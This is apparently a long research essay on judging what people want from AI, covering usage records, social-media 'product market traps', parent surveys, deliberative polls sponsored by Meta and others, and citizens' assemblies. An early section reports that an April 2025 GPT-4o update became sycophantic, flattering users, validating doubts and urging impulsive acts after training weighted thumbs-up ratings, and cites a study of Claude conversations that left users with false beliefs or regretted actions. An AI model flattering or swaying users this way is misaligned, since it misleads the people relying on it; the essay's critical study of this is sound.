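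Economists have good reasons to trust what people do more than what they say. Giving an opinion takes little effort, which is partly why so many Americans gave one on the fictional Public Affairs Act. Using a product takes time and often money. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and opens it every day knows what it is like and has chosen it over other ways of spending the money. If she tells a pollster that chatbots are useless, her subscription and daily use are probably better evidence of whether she values them. There is also a moral argument for respecting people's choices, because an expert who dismisses them can easily substitute her own tastes for theirs.

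In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much chatbots are worth to their users. In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, offering each a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that users would want $124.50 on average, up from $98 the previous July. Half would accept about $11 or less, so the average depends heavily on a minority who value chatbots a great deal.

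These are large sums for something that most people use for free. But nobody had to give anything up, so these answers also had no consequences for the people giving them, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues more or less acknowledge. The question was also about one person giving up AI while everyone else kept it, and people might answer very differently if everyone gave it up together.

### The update that users liked

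On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to favor answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

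A small change in the weight given to user ratings might be enough to push a model towards flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and user ratings for the rest, the candid answer wins by 6.8 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for 60%, the same scores make the flattering answer win by 6.8 to 6.4, and training then favours flattery.

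OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

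This partly supports the case for release, because a few days of wide use exposed a problem that OpenAI's own tests had missed. But the trial was also a smaller release, and the people in it approved of the model. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the later warning came from users' complaints and how much from its own staff. Either way, someone had to judge the answers against an idea of how the model should behave, and counting approvals could not replace that judgment.

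A person with a weak business plan may well press thumbs up when ChatGPT calls it brilliant. She rates the answer before she knows whether the plan will work, and if her shop closes within a year, she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of the same problem with Claude. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than usual. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

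Sharma and colleagues accept that people may really want to hand over some of their decisions. They mostly measured the potential for harm and gave only examples of regret, so we can't tell what share of satisfied users later changed their minds. A company could find out by asking a random sample of users about the same answer again a month later.

The time people spend on a product can mislead in a similar way. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) found evidence that addiction drives about a third of social media use. If chatbots were similar, a company that measured what people want by hours of use would be counting many hours that its users wish they had spent on something else.

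### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and immediately removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the complaints that soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a tool they had built their work around. Others missed GPT-4o's personality, and one wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

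OpenAI had more than a year of records on GPT-4o but did not anticipate how users would react when it removed the model. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company had assumed that just about everyone would be happy with a better model. The records could show that people used GPT-4o a lot, but OpenAI had to take it away to learn whether they wanted that model in particular or would be just as content with the next one.

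It is harder to say how many people minded. Altman told reporters that "a very small percentage" of users had parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) with a model. Willison recorded an earlier comment in which Altman promised to "watch usage" to decide how long to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and announced that it would retire the model in February.

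Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users at the time of the protest would be 700,000 people, although fewer people use it on any one day. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select a model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Some users may also have left GPT-4o because OpenAI had responded to the protest by improving the personality of its newer models.

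Posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o are better evidence of what the protesters wanted than of how many there were. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% of 1,482 posts and of practical dependence in about 13%. Some people objected to losing the choice itself, whichever model they preferred. In a set of roughly 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed about 10% as mainly about users' rights and the governance of AI. People can't express views like these by pressing thumbs up or choosing a model from a menu.

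These two episodes make it hard to think of a simple rule for when a company should overrule its users. OpenAI regretted trusting users' ratings over its testers' doubts in April, then had to back down in August after trusting its own view of which model was better. Someone who has used a model for a year and can explain why it suits her has probably thought about it more than someone who rates an answer in two seconds. But she may also be attached to something that is bad for her, and her usage records would look much the same in either case.

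### Apps that people would pay to be rid of

The job applicant who lets a chatbot write her covering letters would prefer a rule against the practice, but she keeps using the chatbot because other applicants use one. She could think it over for a month and still make the same choice, so haste and weak will don't explain it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, even though they would prefer that it did not exist. To test the idea, the researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might later make them a real offer and use their answers to decide whether they had accepted it. The table shows the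 average answers of each app's users.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| They leave and everyone else stays | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| They leave, and other participants also get offers to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participants at their university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Answers to the first question alone would suggest that a month of TikTok was worth $55 to its average user. Yet that user would have paid $24 to lose it if the others lost it too. The fall from $55 to $39 occurs because TikTok is less fun when fewer people are on it. The rest of the difference mostly reflects how much people dislike being left out, since there is much less to miss when everyone leaves. When asked why they kept using an app they wished would go away, 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users gave fear of missing out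 as their main reason.

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users would rather have lost the app, so not everyone was trapped. The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, so some of those who would pay for a month without it on campus may just have wanted a break. College students may also worry more than other people about what their friends are doing.

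*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with slightly different figures, addresses two other doubts. Students' disbelief that the joint departure would happen probably did not produce the result. The researchers had said they would carry it out only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, and students thought this about 45% likely for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely were even keener to be rid of the app. A general dislike of phone apps does not explain the result either, because when the researchers ran the same experiment with maps apps, people placed a high value on having them around.

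A defender of revealed preference can accept all this, because the students were making choices with real money at stake. But ordinary usage records can't show whether people would choose a month off TikTok if everyone else left too, because app stores don't offer that choice.

### Students, parents and AI

Students could end up in the same trap with AI. Suppose employers care only about a student's rank in her class. A student who uses a chatbot to write her essays saves time worth £20 but loses learning worth £50. If she is the only one who uses it, she also rises in the ranking, which is worth £60 to her. If she is the only one who doesn't, she falls, which costs her £60. If everyone uses it, the ranking stays the same.

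| | The others write their own essays | The others use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| She uses a chatbot | 20 − 50 + 60 = £30 better off | 20 − 50 = £30 worse off |
| She writes her own essays | No change | £60 worse off |

Each student in the class gains £30 by using the chatbot, whatever the others do. So they all use it, and each ends up £30 worse off than if nobody had. Each would therefore pay up to £30 for the whole class to stop. But the company that runs the chatbot would see that the whole class used it, and if it asked each student how much she would want for giving it up alone, she would say £30, which looks like a benefit.

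Now suppose the lost learning is worth only £10. Everyone still uses the chatbot, but each student is now £10 better off than if nobody used it, and would oppose a ban. The company's records would look the same in both classes.

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues looked for this trap among about 2,000 parents of teenagers. They mostly asked what parents would pay for a three-month subscription, worth $60, to an advanced AI model for their child. As in the social media experiment, the answers could have real consequences. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI than if 20% did.

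In the main experiment, 993 American parents read that AI can improve writing while students are using it. About half of them also read about a trial in which students who had used a chatbot for a term did nearly 20% worse on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered practically the same amount for the subscription. But 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

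A company that looked only at sales would have concluded that the warning made no difference. It could also have misread why parents offered more when more teenagers used AI, since parents might reasonably take popularity as a sign of quality. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by telling other parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure did not significantly change how good parents thought AI was or how many wanted a ban, which suggests they were worried about their children falling behind.

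The evidence for a trap is weaker here than for TikTok. Nobody asked the parents to pay for a ban, so their support for one was only a stated preference. When the researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own children use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind or something similar, although this was the most common type of answer. In a second experiment, where parents did not read about AI's benefits, the warning lowered demand somewhat more. The parents were also buying for their children, who might have wanted something else. Still, many parents would evidently pay for a tool that they would rather no student had.

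### Chatbots that change their users' minds

Anyone who infers preferences from use also has to decide how to treat preferences that use has changed. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who discussed personal matters with the chatbot became keener to do so. If OpenAI had measured demand only at the end of the month, it would have found demand that its own product had probably helped create. This isn't necessarily bad, since people also come to like some foods by eating them. But the company could not tell from demand alone whether people had discovered something they valued or had merely got used to it.

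Chatbots can also change people's views by talking to them. *DeliberationBench* compares this influence with that of deliberative polls. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave.

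About 44% of those who discussed a policy with the chatbot, for ten minutes on average, said it had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their support for a proposal moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include some of the usual randomness in survey answers. But views shifted significantly more than in the travel group.

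Proposals that had gained more support in the four deliberative polls used for comparison also tended to gain more after the chatbot conversations. If there were no real link, a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the questions about chatbots. The travel group showed no sign of this pattern, so the pattern seems to have come from discussing the topic rather than just from using a chatbot.

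The effects of a deliberative poll and a chatbot on people's opinions can be positively associated even if they go in opposite directions on some proposals. Suppose that in the poll, support for a wealth tax rises by 1 point and support for lower corporate taxes falls by 0.5. If the chatbot raises support for the wealth tax by 0.6 points and for lower corporate taxes by 0.2, the association is positive because the wealth tax did better in both cases, even though support for lower corporate taxes fell in the poll and rose with the chatbot.

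The association also doesn't show why people changed their minds. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who ran the experiment, warn in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that models could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They add that a different random sample might have reached different conclusions in the original polls. They therefore treat a missing or negative association as a warning sign, but don't think developers should aim for a perfect match.

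On the political questions, discussion in the deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by an average of 0.31 points, whereas talking to a chatbot left them about as far apart as before. This may be because chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

The questions about chatbots, such as whether they should seem human and whether they should draw on a person's past conversations, are the most awkward for a company that wants to know what its users think. If people discuss these questions with the company's own chatbot and then tell the company what they want, their answers will partly reflect what the chatbot said. The company might learn little about this influence from user ratings, because participants found GPT-5 less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the other models, yet all six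 models had much the same effect on their views.

### What usage records can settle

Usage records and ratings are good evidence of how a product should behave if users notice the effects of that behavior quickly, bear those effects themselves, and have a real alternative. Answer length meets all three conditions. A reader knows at once that an answer is too long, suffers little harm from a wrong choice, and can ask for a shorter one. Flattery fails the first condition because its harm may appear much later. A company can partly make up for such problems by asking people again after a delay, and by offering several models or styles to see which they prefer.

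Usage records are more mixed evidence about where AI should be used. They can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. After the April episode, OpenAI wrote that many people had started going to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It learned this valuable information from releasing the product rather than from a survey. But asking a chatbot about a marriage does not show that the person is glad to have the option, or that their spouse is. In schools and hiring, where people compete with one another, use can be high even if most of them want a ban.

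Usage records are almost no evidence of how fast people want companies to develop AI. A programmer who thinks that AI is advancing too quickly still has good reason to use the newest model, because avoiding it would put her behind her colleagues without slowing anyone down. Researchers could borrow the method of the social media experiment and ask what people would pay, or want to be paid, for every company to delay its next model by a year. But the researchers could not carry out the delay, so the answers would again have no consequences, and they would need another way to get people to take the question seriously.

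## What deliberative polls on AI found

A deliberative poll could ask people how fast they think companies should develop AI, which usage records can't show. But the polls held so far have mostly asked how AI products should behave, and companies that make or use such products sponsored most of the polls. The table lists five that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run. Meta was a sponsor of four.

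| Poll | Company sponsors | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | 1,108 |
| AI agents, October 2024 | Meta | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 |
| AI policies, October 2025 | None named | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 |
| AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum), November 2025 | Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal | 503 in India and the US | – |
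| AI glasses and other wearables, November 2025 | Meta | About 550 in India and the US | Yes |

### How chatbots should treat their users

On the last weekend of October 2023, participants in Meta's first forum on AI met by video in groups of about ten and discussed 38 proposals about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares how participants' answers changed with how the control group's did, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The next table shows the difference between the two groups' changes for six proposals, with an asterisk where it is statistically significant.

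| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't told | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is told | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
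| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| People may use chatbots to help with a relationship without telling the other person | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

Participants became less supportive of chatbots that use past conversations without telling anyone, and more supportive of chatbots that do so openly and let the user delete the record. Support for the open version rose from 75% to 88% in Spain and from 67% to 78% in the United States. Answers in Germany shifted in the same direction, but chance could explain the change.

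On other questions the countries diverged. Over the weekend, support for humanlike chatbots rose in Spain from 38%, the lowest of the countries polled, to 54%, the highest, while in Germany it slipped from 42% to 40%. Support for requiring a chatbot to say it is a bot every time it answers fell from 22% to 6% in Spain and from 34% to 19% in the United States, as people came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at sign-up.

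American participants' support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, but support in the control group also fell by 0.37 points without any discussion. The first questionnaire may have prompted the controls to think about the issue, or they may have seen something in the news. Measuring the effect of deliberation from the participants' answers alone would have overstated it by more than half.

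Comparisons with controls can mislead too. German participants' tolerance of people who secretly use a chatbot's help in a relationship fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04, but it appears to have risen in the table because the controls' fell further, from 3.88 to 3.31. The controls had been more tolerant to begin with, so they may simply have drifted back towards the average. The two German groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event.

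Across the four countries, 30 of 144 comparisons between participants' changes in opinion and those of people who did not take part were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States only four of 36 were, when chance would produce about two. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but on most proposals participants did not move detectably more than non-participants. For example, about 37% of American participants thought informed users should be free to use chatbots for romance, both before and after deliberating.

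Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions count as considered judgements too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. This is reasonable for participants who listened, but someone who paid no attention all weekend would also have given the same answers before and after.

### Agents and AI glasses

Meta's 2024 forum was about AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes it as five independent deliberations because the lab recruited each country's sample separately. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* found that participants wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their behaviour, rather than have it do so by default or ask only once. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without making clear what they were doing. After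 deliberating, they were also less likely to think that AI would reduce loneliness. In 2023 that belief had become more common, by 11 points in Spain, so deliberation doesn't always move opinion in the same direction.

Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were more open to these riskier uses if, for example, the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that Indians and Americans both preferred agents adapted to their culture, provided the agent asked about it instead of guessing from their location or language. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so they don't show how much deliberation contributed to these views. But conditions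 such as the approval requirement are hard to learn from usage records, which might show that few people let agents handle their money, but not what would change their minds.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports fuller figures for the 319 American participants in Meta's forum on wearables, held the same month.

| Proposal | Support, before → after | Average rating, before → after |
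|---|---|---|
| I should control when AI glasses process and record | 72.5% → 85.5% | 7.95 → 8.59* |
| The glasses should choose what to record but ask me first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 5.57 → 5.61 |
| The glasses should always process and decide when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 3.12 → 2.35* |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7% → 80.4% | 6.53 → 7.83* |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 4.05 → 4.25 |
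| There should be no rules for using them in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 4.24 → 3.20* |

The percentages can mislead because many people who had answered "don't know" took a side the second time. Support for letting governments decide rose by seven points, yet the average rating hardly changed. Support for glasses that decide for themselves barely changed, but opposition rose from 55% to 73%. The lab checked that participants and controls had similar opinions beforehand but did not subtract the controls' later changes, so some of these shifts might have happened without the forum.

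Participants also imagined a time ten years ahead when many people wear AI glasses. Their answers were much the same, and 83% still wanted to control what the glasses record. This may be a firm preference, or people may find it hard to imagine how their wishes would change once everyone around them wore a camera.

### AI that makes decisions about people

Two other polls were about where AI should be used. Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues held one on using AI to decide where to settle refugees, to run a welfare-to-work programme and to help with parole decisions. Participants became more supportive of AI in these decisions after learning about the specific cases, according to the abstract published by Stanford CDDRL. Because the poll had a control group, it is better evidence that learning increases support than the usual finding that people who know more about AI like it more. The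 result contrasts with the Mechanical Turk experiment, in which favourable comments hardly changed opinions on parole. However, the poll's overall result doesn't show how much support rose for using AI in parole decisions.

The National Deliberation on AI Policies examined proposals from a Colorado law on software that makes predictions or decisions about people. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the original act required companies to tell people before a high-risk AI system helped make a "consequential decision" about them, and to explain the decision afterwards. Companies also had to assess such systems and avoid discrimination. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the deliberation's design and lists workplaces, healthcare and housing among its topics, but does not include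 the results.

This subject suits a deliberative poll particularly well because people may be unable to learn about it from experience. A tenant turned down by an algorithm may never find out that one was used. A duty to tell people would help inform public opinion as well as protect individuals. But the poll also shows how quickly a specific proposal can go out of date. Colorado has since narrowed the act, and the revising bill would give companies 60 days to correct a violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a policy research group.

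### What participants learned

The organisers tested participants' knowledge before and after the forums. The best results were on questions about definitions. In 2023, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 40% to 60% in Germany, from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. At the forum on wearables, the share who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%.

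Participants learned much less about how AI works. Only 13% of the American participants in the wearables forum could say afterwards what kind of data language models use, compared with 12% before. In 2023, the share of Brazilians who chose an accurate definition of how chatbots work fell from 38% to 37%. The briefing contained the answers to all the 2023 questions.

People can have a sensible opinion about whether glasses should record strangers without knowing how a model learns, just as they can judge a speed limit without understanding engines. Technical knowledge matters more when the question is whether a company can keep its promises. For example, people who think a model can delete anything it has learned may trust a delete button too much.

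The figures also don't show that learning caused the changes of opinion. Chang and colleagues compared participants' opinions with the control group's, but not their knowledge, so some participants may have done better on the knowledge questions only because they had seen them before. They also didn't report whether the participants who learned most changed their minds most, as Fishkin and Luskin had found in earlier polls. Correct answers tended to rise as "don't know" answers fell, which is some evidence that people gained knowledge rather than shed false beliefs.

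Meta's forums on chatbots and agents each surveyed participants once before and once after, so it is unknown whether the changes in their views last. A third survey six months later would be cheap compared with the forum and would show whether people still held their considered views after returning to their usual news and friends.

### Participants who had used chatbots and those who had not

Chang and colleagues found that participants in the 2023 forum generally held similar views, and changed them in the same directions, whether or not they had used a chatbot before. Where the two groups differed, non-users were usually more cautious, and the gaps generally narrowed. This suggests that people don't need to have used a chatbot to respond to arguments about chatbots.

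The largest gaps were in the United States, where users were about 20 percentage points more favourable than non-users to humanlike chatbots, and 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots however they like. These gaps narrowed only slightly after a weekend of discussion. Not every gap narrowed. In Brazil, for example, the gap over whether chatbots may give offensive answers to informed users widened, mainly because non-users turned against the idea.

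A defender of public deployment could say that users knew something the briefing had not conveyed, but age is another likely explanation. Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to several uses of chatbots, including romantic relationships, and younger people were also more likely to use chatbots. The published comparison doesn't separate age from use.

Some non-users also started using AI between the two surveys. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%, and the share in the other countries rose by 7 to 12 points. If nobody changed their answer in the opposite direction, between about a fifth and a third of non-users in each country tried a chatbot. In Turkey, use of AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% around the 2024 forum. Users and non-users may therefore have moved closer together because of the discussion,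 or because some non-users had tried the technology. Chang and colleagues could learn more from their existing data by comparing the non-users who tried a chatbot with those who didn't, although the first group was probably more curious to begin with.

Some of the organisers' conclusions support Altman's premise. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab wrote after the wearables forum that "firsthand experience" would help people understand more concretely what the devices could do. Most of the American participants (57%) had used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing, so the briefing gave many of them some practice with AI.

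### Who took part

The polls' samples were small. The Colorado sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about seven for the national sample of 202. If 60% of the Colorado sample and 50% of the national sample supported a proposal, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2023 forum had 336 to 414 participants in each country, enough to detect a large shift in national opinion but too few to show much about small groups within a country.

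A bigger concern is who agreed to take part. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels. A third were interested in participating, and 1,545 (about 9% of those interviewed) did. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each country's population and concluded that the findings could be generalised to that population. They also found that participants and controls mostly had similar opinions beforehand. But the controls came from the same interested third, so this comparison can't show whether the other two thirds thought differently.

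About 60% of the forum's American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Pew had found a few months earlier that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. Some participants may have counted their bank's chatbot, and ChatGPT had gained users since Pew's survey. Even so, a threefold difference suggests that the forum attracted people who were unusually interested in AI. The weights can't correct for this because they were based on traits such as age and education.

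Holding the events online saves people a journey but excludes anyone without a good internet connection, and an automated moderator may put off others. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation when they learned AI would help run it, and that their willingness depended on their attitude to AI. If this also happens in polls about AI, some of the people with the strongest objections to AI will be missing.

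Others drop out later. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that only 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups of an Indian poll completed the final survey. In the 2023 forum, 39% of the people invited to deliberate did so, while 74% of the controls completed their second questionnaire. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than answering a survey, so the two groups may have differed by the end even if they matched at the start.

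### Who chose the questions

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum and helped to design it. Its main question was what principles should guide how AI engages with users. One question at the Industry-Wide Forum was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Neither question gives participants much opportunity to say that companies shouldn't build such products, or should wait five years.

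The organisers guard against bias in the usual way, with vetted briefings and opposing experts, and Stanford publishes many of the results. The reviewers of the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing included academics, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Broxmeyer (2024) writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta published the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too.

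These safeguards seem to have worked reasonably well for the questions asked. Meta makes its money largely from advertising based on what people do online, yet its forum included a question on whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise conversations. A company that wanted only flattering answers would probably have left this question out. After deliberation, 32% of Germans and 43% of Americans were in favour, rising to 58% and 71% if the user gave permission.

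The advisory committees that checked the briefings for Meta's forums also supplied many of the experts, so if a committee overlooked an argument, the experts might well overlook it too. A fifth of American participants in the wearables forum agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, although over 90% said it gave everyone a chance to take part.

### Deliberation compared with use

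People tend to like AI better after deliberating about it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and in every one, more people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives after deliberating than before. The increases ranged from one percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the United States, the share rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. The 2025 group was less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group was beforehand.

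These increases are about as large as the effect of using ChatGPT in the British experiment with office tasks (5 to 8 points). But using ChatGPT and deliberating may have affected support for limits differently. The British users became less likely to want the government to restrict some forms of AI. Deliberation made people more positive about AI but also more insistent that chatbots ask before using their data, and the American participants in the wearables forum became more opposed to having no rules.

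This comparison is rough. Wanting a chatbot to ask permission isn't the same as wanting the government to restrict AI, and support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses hardly changed. The British result comes from a randomised comparison, whereas the forum figures on AI's impact are before-and-after changes over a longer period. Some forum participants also started using chatbots during that period, so their answers may reflect chatbot use as well as deliberation.

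*DeliberationBench* offers a closer comparison because it put the American questions from the 2023 forum to people who talked to a chatbot. Their average movement of 1.30 points still can't be compared directly with the forum's effects of about half a point, because the first figure counts each person's movement in either direction, while the second is the net change for the whole group. If half the participants moved up by one point and the other half down by one, the first measure would be one and the second zero.

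People who only practised with the chatbot, by talking to it about travel, did not show the forum's pattern of net changes. Among people who discussed the proposals with it, opinions became slightly more spread out, whereas in the deliberative polls they had moved slightly closer together. The increase wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group, so the chatbot may not have caused it. But participants in a deliberative poll spend most of the weekend hearing from people who disagree with them, which someone talking alone to a chatbot doesn't have to do.

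## Citizens' assemblies and company consultations, and what was done with their advice

Several citizens' assemblies and panels have written joint advice on AI since 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public to help shape the rules for their chatbots. The clearest effects so far have been small changes to those rules.

### Belgium's panel

In the first half of 2024, Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to bring 60 Belgians to Brussels for three weekends between February and April. Petit and Oleart (2026) attended all three for *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The participants saw demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, from medicine to weapons, questioned experts and worked in small groups. The organisers asked them what they thought of AI's development in Europe, what risks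 and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

The members wrote nine key messages. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the first was that AI should help people at work without replacing them. The organisers had asked for broad "visions" rather than specific recommendations, and *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, lists this among the panel's strengths. But asking for visions also made the advice easy to accept and hard to follow up. A minister could agree that AI should assist workers and still vote for or against almost any law about automated hiring. The ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, had received 50 recommendations from an earlier panel on European democracy, so it knew how to ask for more specific advice.

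The panel also came too late to influence the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, 11 weeks before the panel's first weekend. The ministry instead hoped the panel would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. The members presented their messages on 25 May, about a month before the EU adopted the agenda on 27 June.

Press Club Brussels reported that the AI Act still did not fully match the members' concerns, especially about AI's environmental effects and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Deepfakes were also one of the few subjects on which the experts had been critical, so the members' concerns may partly reflect what the experts told them. In any case, Belgium could not have reopened the law by itself.

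### Assemblies in Britain, Switzerland and Ireland

Britain's People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit. Its members, who came from across England, questioned experts, went to public events held alongside the summit and followed the summit itself from outside, through the news. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as their first recommendation. The governments that could have created such a body were at the summit.

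Two weeks later, the organisers were pleased to report that the charity Global Action Plan had mentioned the panel in its write-up of an event on AI and climate change. The panel had value for the people in it. One member said the week had left them "with a lot of hope" and wanted the process to continue. But the organisers were still looking for someone to act on the panel's advice, and in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) they asked readers where else people had cited or used its work.

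A more recent assembly had a similar problem. In November 2025, the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) presents their 20 proposals alongside a survey of 734 residents, which helps readers judge how typical the members were. But universities can only publish proposals and depend on others to turn them into policy.

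Ireland has more experience of acting on such advice, since citizens' assemblies came before its referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a parliamentary committee on AI included an assembly among the 85 recommendations in its first report. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee recommended one again in June 2026, and that its vice chair, James Geoghegan, said the government must set one up. The repeated recommendation suggests that the government had not yet committed to one.

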